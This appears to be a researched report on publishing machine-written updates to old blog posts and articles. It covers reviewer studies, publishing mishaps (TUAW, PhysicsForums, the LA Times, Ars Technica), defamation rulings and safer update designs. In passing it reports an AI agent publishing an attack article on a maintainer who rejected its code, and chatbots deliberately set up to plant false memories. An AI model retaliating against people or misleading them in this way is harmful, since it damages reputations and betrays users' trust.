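Errors are most likely to be published when the reviewer doesn't compare the update with the original post and the fetched passage. Suppose the blogger who wrote about the Fund in 2019 receives an update that says "Since 2019 it has had 14 staff." The blogger may remember the number 14 and approve the sentence without noticing that the original gave that figure only for 2019. Showing the 2019 sentence and the fetched passage on the same screen would make that mistake less likely.

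Deccan Herald reports that, in related experiments with written material, people who received misleading AI summaries or chats retained less of the true information from their reading and felt less confident about what they recalled. MIT Media Lab researchers found that chatbots that inserted false details into a conversation caused more false memories than ordinary text did. Those chatbots were set up to mislead, but the result is still a reason not to ask the model that wrote an update whether the update is right.

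Accurate machine-written text can still be good for readers. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on knowledge tests than people who read human-written texts.

### When machine help improves a review

The experts who scored 60.8% on their own became much more accurate when they reviewed a checker's objections. In each of three further rounds, Huang and colleagues showed them a stronger checker's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and the experts decided which side had the better case. Their accuracy on the hidden test claims rose to 80.4% after the first of these rounds and 90.9% after the third. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, but the experts didn't just copy the checker. When an expert had been right and the checker was wrong,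 the expert kept the right answer about 83% of the time.

The number of test claims that needed an expert also fell, from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round. The three rounds of objections took about a third of the experts' total time. In a simulation, reviewing a random 75% of the disagreements gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, so a publisher that can't settle every dispute might still get most of the benefit.

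*FactReview* (2026) reports that reviewers of 36 research papers identified an average of 9.4 issues per paper with its tool, compared with 5.6 without it, and spent 74.1% less time. The additional issues may not all be valid, and the tool can run a paper's code, a check that has no equivalent for most blog posts. Still, the result suggests that machine assistance doesn't always make reviewers careless.

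These studies seem to conflict with Irons and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations cause people to miss errors, probably because the explanations had different purposes. Irons and colleagues had a model defend the answer under review, while the experts in *DeepFact* formed their own view first and then saw evidence against that view. For a machine update, a useful prompt to the checker would be "find a reason to reject this sentence", and the reviewer should look at the source before reading the reply.

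Even that arrangement works only if the reviewer or the checker is right. In the first round of objections, the expert and the checker both started with the wrong answer on 11.2% of the hidden test claims, and the experts corrected none of these. If the reviewer and the checker both rely on the directory, the published post will still list the Fund's staff as 20.

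## Cases of machine text added to published writing

Publishers have put machine-written text into old articles, forum threads and opinion columns, sometimes under the names of people who never saw it. Few of the documented cases involved a live search for new facts, so they only partly resemble machine-fetched updates.

### Rewritten articles under old bylines

The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) covered Apple from 2004 until its owner, AOL, closed it in 2015. Yahoo sold the web address to Web Orange Limited in 2024, according to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm*. The sale didn't include the articles. The new owner therefore took old ones from the Internet Archive and published AI-rewritten versions, as MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) reports.

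The rewrites carried the names of real former staff, who in many cases hadn't written the originals. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that the site listed dozens of journalists with AI-generated photos in place of their own. One of them was Christina Warren, who had last written for TUAW in 2009. Tsai (2024), a blogger who collected reactions to the relaunch, quotes her as saying her name was on more than 1,500 articles. New posts also appeared under her name. AppleInsider's *Ad agency zombifies TUAW with AI copy, recycled bylines* reports that a quick look at the site turned up "clear hallucinations" and phrases copied word for word from AppleInsider.

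Warren noticed the site and publicized it on social media. The owner then replaced her false byline with an invented name, "Mary Brown," and replaced other well-known writers' names with similarly generic ones, but left the machine-written articles online without correcting them.

TUAW is an extreme case of a full rewrite. The owner apparently had no permission to use the names and little interest in accuracy, so the case is not evidence of how often a careful publisher would make mistakes. A more respectable publisher could still harm authors in the same way. TUAW's writers had left years earlier and had no reason to check the site, and anyone who looked up their early work would have judged them by sentences they never wrote.

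### Backdated posts on PhysicsForums

PhysicsForums is a science discussion site that Greg Bernhardt founded in 2001, with threads going back to 2003. In one thread dated 2007, a member called ravenprp describes himself as a large language model. Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory* found that an archived copy of his profile from 2019 listed 74 posts, while the live profile listed 2,891. An electrical engineering student wrote the original posts. The added posts also present him as a biologist, an aerospace engineer and a hiring manager at a chemical plant.

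PhysicsForums numbers its posts in the order they enter the database, so a post with a high number and an early date was probably added later. The bloggers at Hall of Dreams plotted 30,000 posts, excluded an archive that PhysicsForums had imported from another forum, and estimated that 115,000 machine-written posts carried false dates. Most had entered the database between March 2023 and February 2024. A sample of these posts appeared under at least 110 members' accounts.

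The numbering is good evidence of backdating, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the posts. Bernhardt's replies largely settle that question. He first told the bloggers that the backdated answers came from "test accounts" in an internal test of a bot for threads that had gone more than a year without a reply. After a member raised the allegation on the forum, he published an *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, taking sole responsibility and calling his decision "shameful and unethical". He admitted using real accounts, which he had taken for decade-old spammers' accounts, though he couldn't be certain. He also said he had removed all the AI text.

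Bernhardt didn't confirm the figure of 115,000, which remains an outside estimate. His explanation about spammers doesn't fit ravenprp, who had asked for homework help and given other members useful links. It also doesn't fit Bernhardt's own user account, where Hall of Dreams found a post claiming that 0.999… does not equal 1.

Two other experiments on the site were closer to machine updates. Bernhardt had a model write summaries above old threads and lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) below them. In AxelBoldt's complaint, *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads*, a member reported that the discussion in a cosmology thread was reasonable but the FAQ beneath it was "completely wrong". Members couldn't see the FAQs while logged in, so the people best able to spot mistakes rarely saw them. Bing indexed the FAQs and showed a misleading extract from the cosmology one in its search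 results. Bernhardt removed the FAQs after the complaint.

The FAQ in ravenprp's thread included two made-up functions for a graphing calculator, and the summary at the top of the same page repeated them. Hall of Dreams could find those functions nowhere else, including in the calculator's manual, so the summary had almost certainly drawn on the FAQ, which made this circular sourcing within a single page. People had written only 49 of the page's 606 words.

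Alexander Klotz, who wrote for the PhysicsForums blog in 2016, discovered that the site had also added a machine-written summary to the middle of his signed article. The change was small, but of all these cases it is the closest to a machine update published under the original author's name. Readers will assume that the author wrote a summary in the middle of a signed article unless it is labeled otherwise.

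PhysicsForums had kept its old threads at the same addresses for two decades, which made it a useful record of what students and hobbyists once thought. A historian looking for opinions from 2007 could have mistakenly quoted text from a 2023 language model. In the thread *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*, a member asked whether he should check his old posts for a "zombie" double. Most of the others affected will probably never know, because many had left years before and their usernames can't be traced to a person.

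### A machine-written note on a newspaper column

On March 3, 2025, the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, a tool that adds machine-written context to opinion pieces. One of the first pieces it annotated was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, which had removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council a century earlier. The column had already come out on February 25. The tool left Arellano's text unchanged and put its notes in a separate section, which no editor reviewed before it was published.

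According to one note, local histories sometimes describe the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, was the first journalist to spot the note. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that the LA Times removed the notes from the column a day after the launch. The LA Times kept Insights on other opinion pieces.

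Arellano pointed out that much of the coverage had left off the sentence's last four words, which criticize the local histories for playing down the danger. According to Futurism, he didn't think the claims were exactly wrong. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, Hector Becerra, the managing editor of the LA Times, also denied that the note had defended the Klan, but said it was "almost, like, backwards", so some people misread it.

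Arellano and Becerra read the sentence correctly, but it was in the wrong place on the page. It appeared under the heading "Different views on the topic", which made a criticism of poor local history look like a reasonable alternative to Arellano's column. Another note cited unnamed "critics" who thought attention to the Klan's past distracted from Anaheim's modern diversity. A checker that compared each claim with its source might have accepted both notes, because it wouldn't have tested whether they belonged beneath that column.

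Keeping the notes separate limited the damage, as it does with a dated note, and the newspaper could delete them without changing Arellano's words. The Decoder reported that the journalists' union objected more broadly, saying that analysis no editor had vetted would do little to increase trust in the media.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent, and an article attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the dispute on February 13 and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh pointed out in a new post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, that he had never written them.

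Ars pulled the story that same Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. On Sunday, Ars editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologized to Shambaugh and readers. Fisher said the site permits AI-generated material only as a clearly labeled demonstration. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility for the quotations, and Futurism later reported that Ars had fired him.

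Edwards and Shambaugh gave different explanations. Edwards said he was ill and rushing, and that he mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh guessed that the AI tool had made up plausible quotations because his blog blocks AI software. Edwards was in a better position to know, but either mistake could happen in a machine update. Searching the blog for the exact words would have caught either mistake.

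This was a new article, so it resembles an update of an old post only in that a model wrote from a web page, or was supposed to. The other author, Kyle Orland, was in a position more like that of an old post's author. He said that he had always followed the site's rule on AI, yet his name was on an article with invented quotations that Edwards said he himself was responsible for. An old post's author would have even less chance to prevent such an error.

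In 2026, the New York Times mistakenly printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation. False words may keep circulating even after an article is retracted. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* reports that chatbots later repeated an invented quotation from an Economic Times story.

### Why a list of mishaps gives no failure rate

*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the New York Times error. Such a list shows what kinds of mistakes happen, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of articles that contained machine-written text without causing trouble, which nobody has published.

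Even the number of failures is incomplete, because it includes only those that somebody noticed. A reporter spotted the Klan notes within about a day, and Shambaugh quickly recognized that Ars had misquoted him. The false posts on PhysicsForums began in March 2023, but it took 20 months for a member to notice that an account last used in 2012 had posts dated 2022. Other members blamed a database error. Lists of failures probably miss a larger share of the errors in old posts than in current news, because old posts have fewer attentive readers.

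### A reporter accused of the crimes he covered

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials in Germany. In 2024 he entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. The chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. These were descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also gave his full address and telephone number, and offered directions to his home.

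Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person could be considered the author of the statements. A Bavarian data protection official then contacted Microsoft. The accusations disappeared but came back a few days later. Microsoft eventually added an automatic reply saying that Bernklau was innocent.

Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes Copilot's false accusations against Bernklau to its training data, where his name presumably appeared repeatedly beside words about abuse and fraud. This is plausible but unproven, since Microsoft hasn't published the data. Software that updates old posts could easily make the same mistake with a court report, although Copilot wasn't updating one in this case. The page contains at least the reporter's and the defendant's names, and a search for later developments may return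 other pages that contain both. If the model confuses the two people, the accusation appears on a news site, where readers have more reason to believe it than in a chat.

A false sentence in an article is easier to correct than a false answer from a chatbot, because the publisher can change the sentence if someone reports the error. EU data protection law gives people a right to have false information about them corrected. But according to heise online, OpenAI says it can't block only the false information about someone, so a block would affect everything about that person.

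The Nieman Lab article itself wrongly says that Mark Walters, an American radio host, successfully sued OpenAI over a false accusation. The case was still undecided in 2024, and Walters lost in May 2025. Such errors can be difficult to correct, because a model that compared the two accounts might write that Walters "later lost", as if he had won first.

### Court rulings on false AI statements

Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT summarized a real lawsuit for a journalist and falsely said the suit accused him of embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the Georgia court rejected his claim for three independent reasons, the first being that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, says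 the court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to standard industry practice. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

The ruling seems even less useful to a publisher of machine updates, because the journalist knew he was using a chatbot, while someone reading an updated post may see only a human author's name.

On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later. The decision does not establish that Google is liable.

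On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I in Germany granted two publishing companies an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews, which had linked them to scams and subscription traps. The model had confused the publishers with other companies that were in fact dubious. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that none of the linked sources made the connection. The judgment, LG München I (2026), allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

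The main dispute was whether the Overviews were Google's own statements. German law generally makes a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court held this protection didn't apply because an Overview is a newly composed text. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answer. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that, in the court's view, Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

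The publishers' lawyers also warned Google by email on February 2, but Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address. The publishers resubmitted it through an online form, and Google asked for more information on February 24. The publishers say a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. A publisher that updates hundreds of old posts will need a faster way to handle complaints.

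Vetrugno sees a pattern in the Munich ruling and three other German decisions. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm applied competition law to false AI statements, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". His conclusion is too confident for now, because Google is appealing the Munich ruling and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

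A publisher of machine updates may nevertheless be in a weaker position than Google. Suppose an update to the post about the Pellam Lamp Fund says that Miriam Tolland left in 2023 "after money went missing", because the model has confused her with the director of another charity. Google could argue that it was displaying information from other sites, but the publisher has printed the accusation in its own article and had the fetched pages to check it against. None of these rulings settles whether the blogger who wrote the 2019 post would also be liable for a sentence that the publisher's software added under the blogger's name.

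## Safer ways to bring back an old post

Leaving an old post alone can mislead readers too. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, far-right Facebook pages shared a five-year-old story about the bombing of a Christian church, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. Many people who saw it probably couldn't tell how old it was. The preview card for a shared link shows a headline, a photo and a summary, but not the date, according to the BBC's *Guardian to flag old news on social media*.

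There are rarely enough people to keep old text current. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in the encyclopedia, and few archives have as many volunteers as Wikipedia. On X, volunteers write correcting notes on other people's posts. Indicator reports that the number who write at least one note a month fell by 8.4% as the program shrank in 2025. The R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 79.5% of the notes people wrote there between September 2025 and March 2026 still had no verdict from other users at the time of its count.

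A machine update therefore only has to be better than the stale post it replaces. Confabulation can make the update worse, because it adds sentences that were never true and gives them a new date. A stale sentence was usually true once, and readers who see its date can allow for its age.

### Labeling the post's age

The Guardian made its age warnings more prominent in April 2019 by moving them from beneath the time stamp to above the headline and highlighting them in yellow, as Tobitt reports. For articles more than 12 months old, the Guardian also added the year of publication to the picture shown with shared links, so people see it even if they don't open the article. *Facebook tackles a persistent problem* (Abril, 2020) describes a similar plan at Facebook to warn anyone about to share an article more than 90 days old.

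Software can produce such a label from the publication date alone, without a language model that might invent something. The label takes almost no work to add, and it stops readers from mistaking an old post for a new one as long as the software uses the original date and not one that a plugin like RevivePress has reset.

But readers can't learn from an age label who runs the Pellam Lamp Fund now. The label also casts the same doubt on every sentence, even those whose facts are unlikely to have changed. Support for age labels comes mostly from argument and from what the Guardian's staff saw people sharing.

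### Flagging doubtful claims for a person

A machine can also look for doubtful sentences and leave the writing to a person. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that does this for Wikipedia. Given a fact from one article, CLAIRE searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it, and bases each new search on what it has found. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or have a model explain a technical term. It then scores how likely a contradiction is, from 0 to 1, and shows the editor the evidence.

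Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE, which highlighted doubtful claims in their browser. They spent another 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary pages, where false alarms take up more of an editor's time. When they ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these. If an archive of 400 posts contained 60 claims per post and CLAIRE flagged them at the same rate, an editor would have to check about 1,500 flags, about 720 of them false alarms. Checking all the flags at three minutes each would take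 75 hours, not including the time to write corrections.

CLAIRE isn't accurate enough to edit by itself. In a harder test on 478 facts, it scored a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used GPT-4o, so a current model might do better. It confused people who shared a name, and it compared statements about different years when the sentence gave no date. It also sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction, so it might flag the author's forecast about the Fund, though a person could dismiss that flag in seconds.

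This design prevents confabulated text from reaching readers, because the machine publishes nothing. It still misses some outdated claims, and it requires a person who is willing to write. CLAIRE compares Wikipedia only with itself, so it can't find a fact that is out of date throughout the encyclopedia. A version for blog posts would have to search the web, and it could flag a correct staff number because of an outdated directory.

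### Adding a dated note

The next step up is to put a dated, machine-written note beside the original post, with a signature such as "Written by software and checked by this site's editor. The author has not reviewed it." This leaves the author's text intact, but the note can still be false or unnecessary, and readers have to reconcile it with the post.

A note also takes less time to check than a rewrite. The discussion forum LessWrong used to advise people who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words on the result. At that rate, checking 100-word notes on 400 posts would take about 13 hours, while checking 1,000-word rewrites of them would take about 133 hours.

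Nobody seems to have tested signed machine notes on an archive of old posts. The closest large trial is Community Notes, X's system for adding short, sourced notes to other people's posts. Most of these posts are recent, so the trial is better evidence about writing and reviewing notes than about finding what has changed since 2019.

### AI-written Community Notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes, but only people rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful.

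*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, which the paper's own team at X runs. It first predicts which posts could earn a helpful note. Two models then search the web and X, and draft a note unless the post needs none or they can't find good enough sources. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so a note can't claim that a photo is old unless a source shows the same photo. After submission, the software monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

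Very few drafts are ever displayed. In June 2026, in one of the four streams of posts it read, the system drafted notes for 69,857 posts and submitted notes for 14,124. Based on ratings, X displayed notes on 1,361, or about 2% of the posts with drafts. Even so, the system wrote 52% of all notes X displayed that month.

Three studies compare how often notes by AI systems and people reached display:

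| Study | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | Notes from February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

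Li and Bakker found the opposite partly because of timing. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, about two thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. But when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time. Good AI writers seem to be about as helpful as the volunteers, and perhaps a little better.

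In Li and Bakker's comparison of AI and human notes, the AI notes' most distinctive fault was that they weren't needed. Critics gave this reason in 36.6% of their ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of their ratings of human notes. The AI writer sometimes mistook jokes or personal opinions for factual claims. An updater that made the same mistake would add unnecessary notes to old posts.

### What the ratings leave out

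People may rate a note helpful without checking its sources, so a helpful rating doesn't prove that the note is true. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who criticized notes called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6% of critical ratings). This is mildly reassuring, but these raters may not have checked the sources either.

Review did stop some serious mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note that users voted against displaying. It placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". The bot's information apparently didn't include Trump's return to the presidency, and similarly outdated information could also introduce errors into a machine update.

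Another false note said that MSNBC's video of an October 2025 protest was from 2017. Before the vote, X showed the draft only to certain users, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz published a post based on the claim and later deleted it. A publisher should therefore keep proposed updates private until someone approves them.

Getting people to improve a draft is harder than getting them to vote on it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which a model drafts and then revises based on users' suggestions. De and colleagues analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The feedback made the notes more helpful on average, but X displayed only 1.8% of the versions. Since each revision counts as a new note, the share of posts with a displayed note could be higher, but no more than about 3%.

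A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem. The typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one. When a note changed, only 40.9% of the people who had rated the first version came back to rate the second. The comparison may be unfair to collaborative notes, because about three quarters of these posts had attracted no other notes and may have been harder or less popular. Still, a publisher can't count on readers to improve machine drafts over several rounds.

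Old posts would have an even greater shortage of raters. A note on X effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and a blog post about a small lamp charity may never attract ten people willing to rate a note. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed. At its assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, each displayed note took more than seven hours of volunteers' time. Most publishers will have to rely on one careful editor instead, which these studies didn't test.

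Relying on a few AI writers also lets one system's mistake affect many posts. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, by Indicator's count. A publisher that runs one updater across its whole archive has the same problem.

### Approving edits one claim at a time

Some posts need a correction in the text itself, for example when readers will copy an old price or dosage without looking at a note. The machine can then propose each change separately, as with the change logs in Knowledge Pull Requests. LessWrong's editor similarly lets an author give an AI agent permission to comment on a draft without changing it, and then accept or reject each suggested edit.

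If each change needs its own approval, a reviewer can accept Jonas Feld as the Fund's director and reject the claim that it has 20 staff. But a changed name can alter what the next sentence implies, so the reviewer should reread the surrounding paragraph after accepting an edit.

Of the four designs, this one requires the most work from the reviewer per change and puts the most machine-written text into the author's prose. Wikipedia editors approved most of WINELL's suggestions, which shows that people can find such edits acceptable, but there is no good evidence that approving claims separately catches more errors than approving a whole diff.

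### Measures that make any update safer

A publisher can combine several other measures with any of these designs. Only some of them have experimental support:

| Measure | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of sources | Planted pages and fake news sites | The model misreports a good page | Mostly argument |
| Saved copy of each fetched page | The page changes before anyone checks it | The page was wrong when the software saved it | Argument |
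| Quoted passage for each claim | Claims without a source, and slow checking | The passage is accurate but outdated | Experiment with people checking answers |
| "Nothing reliable found" as an accepted result | Invented replacements for old facts | The post stays out of date | Experiments on rewarding abstention |
| Author's consent | Words the author never approved | Errors the author doesn't notice | Argument |
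| Visible edit history | Changes that readers can't see | Errors that nobody looks for | Argument |

An approved list works best if the publisher writes it for the subjects it covers. Li and Bakker checked the sites cited in AI and human notes against Media Bias/Fact Check, and found ratings for only 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Many of the unrated links were to social media. For the Fund, a better list might contain its own website, the charity regulator and the local newspaper. Someone has to maintain the list, since a trusted web address can change owners.

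Saved copies take up some storage and may raise copyright questions if the publisher displays them. Showing them only to editors avoids most of the copyright problem.

A publisher could encourage an updater to abstain by scoring it on approved updates minus rejected ones, instead of on how many posts it refreshed. X uses a similar score, the "hit rate", to limit how many notes an AI writer can write each day. X subtracts the writer's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and divides by all its recent notes, apart from undecided notes with few ratings. A writer with 20 helpful notes, five unhelpful ones and 75 undecided ones with enough ratings to count has a hit rate of 15%. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Declining to write doesn't lower the rate, but a bad note does, even if the writer later deletes it. Li and Bakker's writer declined 6.9% of posts because it had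 too little evidence.

Publishers can easily provide an edit history, since most publishing software already stores old versions. If they don't, an outside site may. News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news articles, recorded five changes to the Guardian's *A mission for journalism in a time of crisis* (2017) and lets readers compare the versions. An edit history mainly helps people who already suspect a problem, so a machine update still needs a notice on the page.

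Asking an old post's author for consent takes time, and many authors can't be reached. If the author doesn't reply, the publisher can still add an age label or a signed note, neither of which attributes new statements to the author.

### Rules at LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written text in a visibly separate block that names the model. The rule also covers human writing that a model has substantially revised and AI-written text that a person has edited. Light edits, code, and facts that an author found with AI help but put into their own words are exempt. The site runs new posts through an AI-text detector and automatically rejects those that score too high.

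LessWrong's main reason is that readers take a signed sentence as testimony about what its author believes, and may ask why the author is so confident. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may have no answer. The problem is worse for old posts, whose authors may not know that the new sentence exists.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts, and that readers would take the block as a sign of worthless text. He suggested that authors could instead declare that they stand by a post as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including some of the site's most respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging this. If so, an author's quick approval is weak evidence that a machine update says what the author thinks. The moderators also told Nanda that his posts were acceptable, which suggests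 that the written rule is broader than the one they enforce.

Others criticized the design of the blocks. One moderator wanted them to look more like quotations, so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the main text. A user at first thought that only the paragraph with the model's name was machine-written. A signed note on an old post should therefore have a clear beginning and end.

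The EA Forum (2026), a site for discussing effective altruism, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed AI use when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels, based on a detector's score, that range from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". One user objected that a rule about wording misses people who repeat a model's bad research in their own words.

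If a machine update replaced "Miriam Tolland" with "Jonas Feld", LessWrong would probably count it as a light edit, and a detector would be unlikely to flag two changed words in a human-written post. But a wrong name would be much worse than a clumsy machine-written paragraph. It would be better to label every factual change to an old post, however short.

### Wikipedia's ban

English Wikipedia has a stricter rule. On March 20, 2026, its editors voted 40 to 2 to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous rule had covered only articles written from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Earlier proposals had failed because editors found them too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026).

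Quartz describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to do basic copyediting on their own writing if it adds no content, and to translate if they know the original language well enough to check the result. The policy warns that models can change meaning beyond what an editor asked for. Some people naturally write like a language model, so the policy also warns against acting on writing style alone. This makes the rule fairer to them but harder to enforce.

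The rule appears to allow a tool like CLAIRE, which finds contradictions and leaves a person to write the corrections, but not publishing edits written by WINELL. This prevents models from damaging articles, but leaves some outdated facts in place for longer.

Some evidence suggests that a blanket ban also stops people who use models well. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models before the ban. Experienced editors said that models widened the range of work they could do, and they knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's standards. Newcomers relied on models to fill gaps in their knowledge, couldn't judge the results as well, and had more of their edits rejected. The study is small, includes only people who had chosen to use AI, and doesn't measure how many errors they introduced. Still, it suggests that a publisher with its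 own staff could compromise by letting experienced editors approve machine text and having everyone else report what looks out of date.
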